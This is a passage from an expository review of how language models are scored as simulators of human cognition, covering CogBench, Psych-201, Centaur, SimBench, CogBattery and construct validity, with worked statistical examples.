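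The names of the tasks can be misleading. Psych-101 contains an experiment called "probabilistic reasoning", but its participants see no wheel, urns or balls. They answer questions such as how likely a random day in England is to be icy and not frosty. Psych-101 also includes slot machines that change over time, but participants in the two closest experiments don't rate their confidence after each choice, which CogBench's meta-cognition metric requires.

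Binz and colleagues checked whether Llama had already memorised the Psych-101 experiments from its original training text, and they found no sign of this. That check does not address contamination from the overlap between the finetuning data and the benchmark.

The size of the shifts doesn't closely match the tasks' overlap with the training data. The four casinos data come from the same study as CogBench's version of the task, yet performance and both behavioural metrics hardly changed. The small amount of data may be the reason, although the balloon task makes up 14 per cent of Psych-101 and its changes were modest too. Performance rose clearly in the two tasks that were not in the training data, so CogBench measured more than memorisation of that data.

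### What the shift is evidence for

For the seven metrics from familiar tasks, the shift mainly shows that the training worked. Centaur learned to predict human responses one at a time, and when it then played the same games itself, its behaviour became more like people's. This was intended but not guaranteed. The shift doesn't show how Centaur would behave in a decision task it wasn't trained on.

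The other three metrics are more informative. Prior weight and meta-cognition both moved significantly towards people, while the shift in likelihood weight could be noise. The two significant shifts may simply reflect Centaur getting better at the tasks. The meta-cognition score rises with accuracy, and Centaur's performance in the restless bandit went up sharply. In the urn task, people are not far from Bayes' rule, so a model that at first largely ignores the wheel gets closer to both people and Bayes' rule as it gives the wheel more weight.

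The same concern applies to all ten metrics. A base model that often misunderstands a game and plays almost at random will move towards the human score of 1 as soon as it starts to play sensibly, whether or not it plays like a human. Thinking mode alone moved Qwen3 closer to that score in 22 of 30 comparisons. Ten out of ten is a better result, but the comparison suggests that a move towards the human score is more likely than a coin flip to begin with, so the odds of getting ten out of ten by chance are probably higher than one in 1,000.

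Two experiments could separate these explanations. In one, researchers would train a copy of Centaur without the horizon, two-step, balloon, casino or discounting data and run CogBench again. If all ten metrics still moved towards human scores, the model would have learned something general about how people decide. In the other, they would finetune Llama on transcripts of the same games played by artificial agents that play well but not like people. This control model would learn the format and rules as thoroughly as Centaur did, so only the part of Centaur's shift that it didn't share would be due to the choices being human.

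Neither experiment would show whether Centaur follows the instructions or relies on regularities in the transcripts. Researchers test this by altering the prompts. CogBench also doesn't show whether Centaur lost other abilities during finetuning, although Binz and colleagues found that its scores on general-ability benchmarks held steady.

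## Scoring models by how well they predict individual choices

CogBench's metrics summarise how a model behaves in a task. The alternative is to replay a real person's session and score how well the model predicts each response, usually by the average negative log-likelihood (NLL). With this method, researchers don't have to decide in advance which habits matter, because anything that makes a choice more or less likely can affect the score.

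A model can match the average person and still predict individuals badly. Suppose people repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one, and half of them always play safe while the other half always take the risk. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 matches the average choice rate exactly, but its NLL is 0.69, the same as random guessing. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever the person chose last time has an NLL of 0.11 from the second round on.

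A model can also predict a person's choices well but behave differently from that person when it makes its own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that repeats the last choice with a fixed probability. Suppose a person plays two slot machines and changes machine in 5 per cent of rounds, usually for a good reason. A model that always gives a repeat a probability of 0.95 gets an NLL of 0.20, which looks excellent, because the person's previous choice already reflects what they have learned. When the model makes its own choices, it stays on each machine for about 20 rounds at a time whether or not the machine pays, and picks the better one only half the time.

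Real models can also match a group's overall behaviour without matching how its members behave individually. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a Llama 4 model that reproduced how cooperation develops in a network of players, but not the variety of people's strategies or how they responded to one another.

### What post-training does to the predictions

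Binz and colleagues built Psych-201 to make this kind of comparison on a large scale. They asked researchers on social media to contribute transcripts of their experiments, and collected 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. That is about 3.5 times as many people as in Psych-101, which forms part of the new dataset. The additions include studies of children, comparisons between countries, and many more language tasks. In one language task, participants see compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to show whether each is a real English word.

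Binz and colleagues studied three families of open models: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. In each family, they compared base models with versions post-trained to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. They tested the models on up to 100 held-out participants per dataset.

NLLs vary widely between experiments, since a word that someone types freely is much harder to predict than a choice between two keys. Binz and colleagues therefore measured the effect of post-training with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation:

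$$d = \frac{\text{mean NLL after post-training} - \text{mean NLL of base model}}{\text{standard deviation of the NLLs}}$$

If the base model averages 0.60, the post-trained model averages 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.40, d is 0.1. A positive value means post-training made the predictions worse. Binz and colleagues calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results, so an experiment with a thousand responses counts as much as one with a million.

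| Post-trained models compared with their base models | Average d |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Vision | 0.07 |
| Instruction-tuned, Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-tuned, Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction-tuned, Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. With a d of 0.11 and normally distributed scores, a random NLL from the post-trained model would be higher than a random one from the base model only about 53 per cent of the time. But the base model did better in almost every comparison.

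The prompt format doesn't seem to explain why assistants predict people's choices less well than base models. Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, which marks who is speaking, while base models receive plain text. Binz and colleagues used plain text for all models because even the assistants predicted people better that way. The gap was larger when the assistants used their own templates.

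The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen. The base models improved over the same period, so the gap would have widened even if the newer assistants predicted people just as well as the older ones. Binz and colleagues tested for this trend only in Qwen. They also couldn't include models such as Claude or GPT, whose developers don't release the base versions.

Post-training worsened predictions in every domain, most of all in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language. They also suggest that base models learn people's reasoning shortcuts and biases, which training for correct answers then removes. These explanations are plausible, but they didn't test them directly. Centaur's finetuning on human choices improved predictions even on new tasks in Psych-201, so post-training doesn't have to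 make them worse.

### Telling the model who the participant is

Researchers who simulate people often start the prompt with a description of the person, a technique called persona induction. Binz and colleagues tested it by placing a short interview before each transcript. The interview gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where the dataset included them.

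The interview made almost no difference. The benefit ranged from d = −0.02 for a small Llama assistant to d = 0.02 for the 70-billion-parameter base model. Restricting the test to developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour, didn't change the result.

This may be because the transcript already reveals more about the person than the interview does. After 50 choices, a model can estimate how cautious someone is, and her age adds little. If so, the interview should help most in the first few trials, which an average over the whole session would hide. The result is therefore weaker evidence about simulations based only on a description of the person.

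Detailed descriptions have limits too. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) summarises research on "digital twins", language models given extensive information about particular people. One set of twins predicted individual answers at 87.7 per cent of the human ceiling, but their answers varied much less than people's. On new material, the correlation between twins and their human counterparts averaged only about 0.20.

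### Why CogBench gave the opposite answer

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models with RLHF were 11.7 per cent closer to the average human across the ten metrics, but they didn't adjust for the models' size or family. Psych-201 compares each model with its own base version, which avoids this problem and makes its result stronger evidence about what post-training does to a model.

The age of the models may also matter. CogBench's models date from 2023 or earlier. In Psych-201, the gap was only 0.02 for Qwen2, which came out in 2024. If the Qwen trend extends to earlier models, post-training did little harm to the models in CogBench. That would explain why Coda-Forno and colleagues didn't find RLHF harmful, but not why they found it helpful.

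Another difference is that CogBench uses only the answer a model chooses, while the NLL depends on the probability the model gives to each answer. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose A and 30 per cent choose B. A base model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an NLL of 0.61. If post-training raises that probability to 0.95, the NLL rises to 0.93, because the model now gives a probability of only 0.05 to the answer that 30 per cent of people choose. At temperature zero, both models always choose A, so CogBench gives them the same score.

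Binz and colleagues checked whether this overconfidence explains their result. In the example, A is the most likely answer for both models, so both predict 70 per cent of choices correctly. If post-training only made models more certain, accuracy should stay the same. They measured accuracy on the experiments with discrete choices and found that it also fell after post-training. Greater certainty therefore can't be the only cause, although it may account for much of the gap in NLL.

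Overconfidence may matter more in other kinds of task. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares models with students answering test questions. Most models put nearly all their probability on one answer, so the study adjusted each model's temperature to match the spread of the students' answers as closely as possible. This flattens the probabilities without changing which answer is most likely. After the adjustment, instruction-tuned models matched the students slightly better than base models did.

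Post-training may also affect how well a model uses a person's earlier choices. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and what people did. They also tested single-round games and choices between lotteries, where they compared the model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each option.

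| What the models predicted | Comparisons won by base model | Comparisons won by post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of multi-round game | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Single-round games | 14 | 57 |
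| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The post-trained models predicted choices better when the players had no history, although their first-round lead was clear only in bargaining. Once the players had a history, the base models predicted much better. They kept this advantage when both models in a pair received the same prompt format.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards how people ought to behave. In single-round games, people's choices are fairly close to game-theoretic solutions, and the post-trained models' predictions correlate more strongly with those solutions than the base models' do (0.41 against 0.28). In longer games, people retaliate, return favours and react to what has happened, which single-round theory doesn't capture.

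The results also fit the simpler explanation that base models are better at continuing a pattern. A transcript of someone's choices contains a pattern, and base models learn only to continue texts. Researchers could test this with Psych-201. If the explanation is right, the gap between base and post-trained models should be small on a participant's first trial and grow over the session.

Either explanation would help reconcile the two studies. In CogBench, a model continues from its own earlier choices rather than a person's. Post-training may bring it closer to the average human simply by helping it play sensibly, while making it worse at predicting one particular person's choices through a session.

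### Asking how a group would answer

Researchers can also compare a model's probabilities with the distribution of answers in a group. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) does this for 45 models on 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and opinion surveys. It presents each question separately, without any individual's earlier answers.

The score is based on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities Q and the human shares P:

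$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i| \qquad S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

U gives every answer the same probability. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than U. If people split 70 to 30, a model that answers 65 to 35 scores 75, while one that answers 95 to 5 scores −25. A model can therefore favour the more popular answer and still score worse than U. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance across a dataset, because the formula fails when people are evenly split.

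The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Allowing models to reason first hardly changed their scores. Five leading models all scored lower, by 1.3 to 4.6 points, when Hu and colleagues asked them about a specific group instead of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are. The researchers chose these questions because groups differ on them, so the drop may be smaller for other questions.

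Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but worsened them where opinion is divided. The effect reversed at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread, and for a two-option question, 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24.

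On average, instruction tuning raised the score by 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues divide this into a 1.74-point loss from less varied answers and a 6.46-point gain from everything else, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following.

Hu and colleagues got the probabilities from base and instruction-tuned models in different ways, which weakens the apparent support for CogBench. For base models, they used the probability of each answer as the next piece of text. They asked the instruction-tuned models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. When they used next-token probabilities for the instruction-tuned models too, every one they tried did much worse, in many cases scoring far below zero. The 6.46 points therefore include the effect of asking a different question.

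An assistant can apparently describe how people would answer much better than it can answer as they do. Psych-201 tests something closer to answering as people do, because it uses each model's probability for the next response. Describing people's answers may be enough for a researcher who wants to forecast a survey, but it is less useful for a simulation in which the model has to act as a participant.

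Among the versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the base model scored 1.21, Centaur scored 8.54 and the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 16.56. The base model and Centaur can be compared fairly because both scores came from next-token probabilities, but the instruction-tuned version had the advantage of stating percentages. Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, did better than Centaur, with a score of 14.50.

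### Scoring the same models in more than one way

Testing the same pairs of base and post-trained models on both CogBench and Psych-201 would be the clearest way to find out why the two disagree, but neither study did this. Binz and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to Centaur and Llama, and Centaur was closer to people than Llama on both.

Namazova and colleagues found that a model can predict a learner's choices better than another model does, yet behave less like that learner when it makes its own choices. They used a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, with the rates swapping after 50 rounds. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simulated learner that follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule. When the models played the game themselves, Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed on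 the same machine throughout. Llama's behaviour was closer to the learner's.

According to their supplementary material, the Llama models were instruction-tuned. The result may therefore be a small-scale example of the disagreement between CogBench and Psych-201, since an assistant predicts choices less well but plays more like the learner. However, the result comes from only one game, and the learner was not a person.

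Namazova and colleagues found a similar problem with human data from the horizon task. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the game itself, it didn't reproduce the difference people show between short and long games. This seems to conflict with the human-like exploration that Binz and colleagues reported for the same task, but the two groups used different measures. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the model picked the better machine, while Binz and colleagues looked at how much it favoured the less familiar one.

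A good prediction score also doesn't show how a model arrives at its predictions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Llama Maverick, a general-purpose model, predicted people's choices in the two-step task almost as well as Centaur, with an NLL 0.03 higher. The paper argues that NLL may reward a model more for statistical prediction than for using the same mechanism as people.

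*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 recent models on how well they predict individuals and how well their combined predictions match the spread of human behaviour. The data come from economic games and personality questionnaires. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on individuals and third on distributions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on individuals and first on distributions. Centaur ranked 18th on individuals but second on distributions.

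Centaur's two ranks are less contradictory than they seem. BehaviorBench takes a single answer from the model for each person and measures how often those answers are right or how far off they are. Suppose again that 70 per cent of people choose A, and that nothing distinguishes them from those who choose B. A model that always answers A is right 70 per cent of the time, but its answers don't vary. A model that answers A at random 70 per cent of the time reproduces the human split, but is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). With single answers, a model therefore has to lose some accuracy to match the human spread. NLL involves no such trade-off, because a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 gets the best possible score and also describes the group correctly.

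The spread of the answers fits this account. Huang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of Centaur's predictions was 93 per cent of the human one, compared with 53 to 70 per cent for six leading general-purpose models. Several of those models were closer than Centaur to the human average, however. Claude Opus 5, for example, missed it by 0.26 human standard deviations and Centaur by 0.38.

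Huang and colleagues also finetuned two general-purpose models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on a mixture of games, surveys and research literature. Both models improved by 46 to 63 per cent on distributions but only 4 to 12 per cent on individuals. One explanation the paper gives is that a model can match a population's behaviour without telling its members apart.

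## Comparing errors condition by condition

A model can have a human-like profile, or predict people's choices well, and still make different mistakes from people. Comparing only effects, which are differences between two conditions, can hide these mistakes.

In the 2-back version of the n-back task, letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each one matches the letter two steps back. Some non-matching letters are lures, which repeat a letter from a nearby but wrong position, such as one step back. People wrongly answer "match" more often to lures than to other non-matching letters. Suppose a person does this for 17 per cent of lures and 7 per cent of other non-matching letters, while a model does it for 43 and 33 per cent. The lure effect is 10 percentage points for both, so comparing only its size would miss that the model makes nearly five times as many errors on the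 non-lures. Checking only the direction of the effect is an even weaker test, because a model that answers at random will pass about half the time.

Some of CogBench's metrics have the same weakness. Model-basedness, for example, doesn't change if a language model boards the same spaceship again 10 percentage points more often than people do after every kind of trip.

### Thirteen tasks with human error rates

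In July 2026, Hou and colleagues reported CogBattery results for 54 open-weight models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. They gave the models text versions of 13 psychology tasks and compared the responses in each condition with those of people in the study each task is based on. The table gives one main measure per task.

| Task | What the model does | Measure | People | Models |
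|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | Repeats digits forwards or backwards | Forward minus backward accuracy | 0.047 | 0.419 |
| N-back | Says whether a letter matches an earlier one | False alarms on ordinary letters (2-back) | 0.071 | 0.328 |
| Operation span | Checks equations, then recalls letters | Letters in the right position | 0.763 | 0.582 |
| Stroop | Names a colour label and ignores a colour word | Extra errors when the two conflict | 0.051 | 0.371 |
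| Flanker | Identifies the middle symbol in a row | Extra errors when its neighbours conflict | 0.059 | 0.125 |
| Go/no-go | Presses for one colour and otherwise holds back | Presses when it should hold back | 0.214 | 0.254 |
| Word list | Recalls 16 words over five rounds | Words gained per round | 1.549 | −0.287 |
| Related words | Picks out studied words from new ones | Extra false alarms on related new words | 0.457 | 0.164 |
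| Source memory | Says who provided information in a story | Accuracy for direct minus indirect speech | −0.078 | −0.027 |
| False belief | Answers questions about a character who is mistaken about where something is | Accuracy | 0.983 | 0.772 |
| Recursive mindreading | Answers questions about what one person thinks another thinks, up to seven levels | Change in accuracy per level | −0.017 | −0.004 |
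| Calibration | Answers two-choice questions in French and rates its confidence | How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.714 | 0.573 |
| Wagering | Classifies letter strings and bets on each answer | Always places the same bet | no figure | 37 of 54 |

For all but two of the 12 measures with a human figure, flanker and go/no-go, the 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes zero. Hou and colleagues chose these measures after seeing initial results, so the count may exaggerate how widespread the differences are. The set-up also explains some of the differences. For example, the word list stays in the prompt, so models recall 13.5 of the 16 words in the first round, compared with 7.2 for people, and have little room to improve in later rounds.

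The n-back result is harder to dismiss. The models showed the human lure effect, but they also answered "match" to 32.8 per cent of ordinary letters, against 7.1 per cent for people. They could barely tell real matches from lures, answering "match" only 4.8 percentage points more often for real matches than for lures, compared with 36.7 points for people. Leaving out the sixteen models that gave nearly the same answer every time reduces the excess of false alarms on ordinary letters only from 25.7 to 23.8 points.

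In the Stroop task, people's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent when the word and the label agreed to 92.5 per cent when they conflicted, while the models' accuracy fell from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word they were supposed to ignore 37.6 per cent of the time, which is about 84 per cent of their errors. People did so 4.2 per cent of the time, about 56 per cent of their errors.

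The same comparison would be a useful test of Centaur, because a lure effect alone wouldn't show that finetuning on human choices makes a model's errors more human-like. If it does, the model's false alarm rate on ordinary letters should move towards 7 per cent.

### Errors that reveal a different task

The kind of error a model makes can show why it fails. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply from 1-back to 3-back, and concluded that the model had a working memory limit of about three items, much like people. Hu and Lewis (2024) tested this conclusion in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* by having models name the earlier letter they were comparing with the current one.

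In the 2-back task, the weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter only 9 per cent of the time. It almost always named the letter one step back, so it was doing the 1-back task instead. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through the sequence, and it drifted more when Hu and Lewis filled its history with 1-back answers. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99 per cent of the time. The fall in accuracy that had looked like a human memory limit therefore came at least partly from failing to understand the task or keep to it.

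Doing 1-back probably doesn't explain CogBattery's false alarms on ordinary letters. A model doing 1-back would answer "match" when a letter repeats the previous one, so it would make errors on lures instead.

The cause of the errors is less clear in the flanker task. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six models rows of letters with two possible responses. The models were nearly perfect when the neighbouring letters called for the same response as the middle one. When the neighbours called for the other response, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, against 93 to 96 per cent in people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and always following the neighbours would give zero. The models may have had trouble ignoring the neighbours or been unable to find the middle of the row.

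Models' errors sometimes resemble people's. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models everyday reasoning problems and found that both were inconsistent in similar ways, solving a problem in one wording and failing it in another. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted wrong answers into categories and found that models' errors were spread across them much as people's were, although order effects were weaker and less consistent in models. Both studies are about reasoning, so they don't contradict the differences Hou and colleagues found in tasks such as Stroop and n-back.

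### Stated confidence and token probabilities

In the calibration task, the models were right less often than people (65.9 against 72.2 per cent) but more confident (85.9 against 79.3 per cent). Their confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were right. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, people scored 0.714 and the models 0.573, with 47 of the 54 models below the human average.

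The models' probabilities were more informative than their stated confidence. Hou and colleagues reran the 51 models that answer without reasoning first and recorded the probability of each answer option. When they used these probabilities to measure confidence, the score across 48 models was 0.705, about the same as people's. In the 41 models with the most complete data, it was 0.763, slightly above people's, but the researchers chose the cut-off for that group after seeing the data. CogBench's meta-cognition metric relies on stated confidence, so a model could do badly on it even if its probabilities distinguish right from wrong answers.

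The bets in the wagering task were an even poorer measure of confidence. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7 per cent of the letter strings correctly but always bet low. To find out why so many models never varied their bets, Hou and colleagues labelled the two bets A and B and then swapped the labels. Of the 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time under both labellings, and only seven usually switched letters to keep betting the same amount. Most of the constant betting therefore came from a preference for a label rather than from caution.

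### What size does to the differences

Nine of the models without a reasoning mode have at least 27 billion parameters. The table compares their average difference from people with that of all 54 models. A positive number means the models' value is higher than people's.

| Measure | All 54 models | Nine large models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, extra errors | 0.320 | 0.043 |
| Calibration, how well confidence separates answers | −0.141 | −0.026 |
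| Digit span, forward minus backward | 0.372 | 0.151 |
| N-back, false alarms on ordinary letters | 0.257 | 0.351 |
| Go/no-go, presses when it should hold back | 0.040 | −0.214 |

The large models are close to people on Stroop and calibration. Their n-back false alarms are no closer, although with only nine models the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from 0.095 to 0.644. In go/no-go, the models are less human-like because they make no mistakes. None of the nine pressed when it should have held back, whereas people did so 21.4 per cent of the time.

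Hou and colleagues found that on seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70 per cent of models scored over one human standard deviation from the human average. If human scores are normally distributed, about 32 per cent of people would score that far from the average. Larger models were not consistently closer to it.

Wu and colleagues found a much clearer benefit from size in CogGym. Among open-weight models, the average answers of larger models tended to track people's more closely on text experiments, with a correlation of 0.81 between size and closeness. Once the team accounted for size, newer models were no better on these experiments.

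The two benchmarks measure different things. CogGym uses a squared correlation, which ignores constant differences. A model that rates everyone as 20 points more blameworthy than people do can still get a perfect score. CogGym's models also had less opportunity to outperform people. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 per cent and people 79 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model also tracked human answers better in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to people's. When a model starts below human level, improvement can bring it closer to people, but in go/no-go the large models had already passed human level.

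### Text versions without time pressure

CogBattery's human figures come from the original studies, and Hou and colleagues didn't give people the text versions. People had to respond quickly in the original Stroop and go/no-go tasks, but the text versions have no time limit, and the letters in the n-back task stay visible. People would probably make fewer mistakes on the text versions. That would widen the gap in n-back and Stroop, where models already make more errors than people, but it could make the large models' perfect go/no-go results look human.

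Wu and colleagues ran this kind of check by recruiting 521 people to do 15 of CogGym's experiments on its own platform. The new participants' average answers matched the original human data with an R² of 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same experiments. So converting the experiments doesn't explain most of the model's gap.

CogBattery also takes only one answer per item, at temperature zero, which can overstate or understate error rates. Suppose a model gives the distracting word a probability of 0.55 and the correct label 0.45 on every Stroop trial with a conflict. It gets all of these trials wrong, but would get about 45 per cent right if it sampled. If the probabilities were reversed, it would make no errors at temperature zero. The models may also have seen some of the published materials in training, and Hou and colleagues didn't test for this.

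### Simulating published experiments

Other researchers test whether models can stand in for the participants of a published experiment. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, rebuilt 12 classic studies in psychology and economics and ran them with AI agents as simulated participants. They analysed the agents' answers with the original statistical tests. One of their two scores is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. The other, the Effect Consistency Score (ECS), compares the sizes of the effects:

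$$\text{ECS} = \rho \times \frac{2\,s_h\,s_a}{(m_h - m_a)^2 + s_h^2 + s_a^2}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' and humans' effect sizes, m is the average effect size and s is the standard deviation, with a for agents and h for humans. The fraction lowers the score if the agents' effects are too large or too small overall. If agents exaggerated every effect tenfold, ρ would be 1, but the fraction would be at most 0.20.

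The best agent had an ECS of 0.265, while a perfect replication with people would score about 0.93. The correlation was never above 0.31, so effects that were large in people were often not large in the simulations. Larger models didn't do reliably better.

In a May 2026 follow-up, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues scored 45 hypotheses from the 12 studies. Where people showed an effect, 50 per cent of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Where the direction matched, 54 per cent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size. In one study, people preferred a sure option when the choice was about gains and a gamble when the same choice was about losses, while the agents often preferred the sure option in both cases.

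The best ECS in the follow-up was 0.292, but the two papers use different scoring methods, so this isn't clear evidence of progress. Mixing answers from ten models did worse than a typical single model in the first paper, but at least as well as most single models in the follow-up.

Both papers require a model to match more than the direction of an effect. However, they still compare effects, so an agent that makes too many errors in every condition could score highly.

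### Whether the task names describe real abilities

A poor n-back score does not by itself show that a model has a weak working memory. Working memory is what psychologists call a construct, something they can't measure directly and have to infer from tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a test's results should correlate with results from tests of similar things, and only with those. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that if two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

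Hou and colleagues looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each of the 13 tasks, and rescaled the columns so that every task counted equally. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. This component would account for 100 per cent of the variance if all the tasks measured a single ability perfectly, and about 8 per cent (1/13), or somewhat more by chance, if they were unrelated.

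The first component accounted for 39 per cent of the variance, about as much as five separate tasks would. It correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, so it largely reflects larger models doing better. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every task, the first component still accounted for 27 per cent of the remaining variance, so size explains only part of what the models' scores have in common. Scores on ordinary AI benchmarks overlap much more. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found, using a slightly different method, that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten such benchmarks.

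To test the labels, Hou and colleagues next sorted the tasks into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. They left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task from the first component of the other 12 tasks. They then added to the prediction the family's average on the other tasks in the same group, after removing what the first component already explained. If working memory is a real ability in models, a family's digit span and operation span scores should help predict its n-back score.

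Adding the groups reduced the prediction error by 3 per cent, with an interval from −5.9 to 6.0 per cent, so there may be no benefit. Of the 600,600 ways to sort 13 tasks into groups of these sizes, 14.6 per cent did at least as well. Tasks correlated no more strongly with others in their group than with tasks in different groups.

To check whether the comparison with random groupings could miss a real pattern, Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groups about as distinct as those in a sample of 345 people who had done five of the tasks. In 97 of 100 simulations, at most 5 per cent of random groupings did as well as the true one, so the comparison would probably have detected groups this distinct in the models' abilities. But the human pattern is uncertain, and the difference between people and models on those five tasks could be due to chance.

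In CogGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others on the same topic, sometimes within a single paper. A model's human-like result on one moral judgement task is therefore weak evidence that it will respond like people on another.

### Robust effects and unreliable individuals

Psychologists have a related problem with people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that "reliable" has two meanings. An effect is reliable if it appears in study after study, and the Stroop effect replicated in every attempt in one large project. A measure of individuals is reliable if it ranks people in the same order each time:

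$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance between sessions} + \text{error variance}}$$

An effect that is nearly the same in everyone is easy to replicate but is a poor way to tell people apart. Suppose the slowing caused by the conflict has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds across people, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation. Ignoring changes between sessions, the reliability is 400 / (400 + 400) = 0.5. If the standard deviation across people were 40 milliseconds and the error stayed the same, the reliability would be 1,600 / (1,600 + 400) = 0.8.

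Hedge and colleagues tested two groups of students twice, three weeks apart. The reliability of the Stroop slowdown was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other, and that of the flanker slowdown was 0.40 and 0.57. Unreliable measures can't correlate strongly, so it is hard to tell whether two tasks measure the same ability. The Stroop and flanker slowdowns correlated at only 0.14, or 0.25 after correcting for unreliability, although psychologists often treat both as measures of response control. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes modified versions of such tasks that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials.

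Even in people, two tasks with the same label may not measure the same ability. Noise is less likely to explain the weak grouping in models, because Hou and colleagues found reliabilities of at least 0.87 for every task except wagering.

A reliable score also needs a link to behaviour outside the test. People who take more risks in the balloon task also report more risky behaviour in real life. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that such links are "yet to be shown for LLMs". Researchers could, for example, test whether the models that pump the most also take the most risks when they manage a budget.

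## Altering the prompt to see what a finetuned model uses

The transcripts given to Centaur contain the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, what they won, and which keys they pressed. A good prediction score doesn't show which of these the model used. People often repeat their choices, for example, so a model could predict many key presses from earlier ones alone. To find out, researchers remove or change part of the prompt and measure how much worse the predictions get.

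Finetuned models often learn accidental patterns in their training data. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) give the example of reading tests in which "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer. Models finetuned on such tests tend to choose that option even when it is wrong.

A model that still predicts people's choices well without the task in its prompt may rely on other clues even when the task is there, so a good score on the full prompt isn't evidence that it used the task. But the model may also fall back on those clues only when the task is missing. How much its score drops when the task is removed is therefore more informative than whether it still does well.

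### Predicting choices without the task

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur with either the task or the person's past choices missing. In one of their experiments, people choose among 30 options, and neighbouring options give similar rewards. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reconstructed the altered prompt for this experiment. It left out the purpose of the task and every reward, so little remained beyond the available options and the person's choices so far. For another experiment, in which people judge a value from several cues, Xie and Zhu removed the cues and left only a series of numbers.

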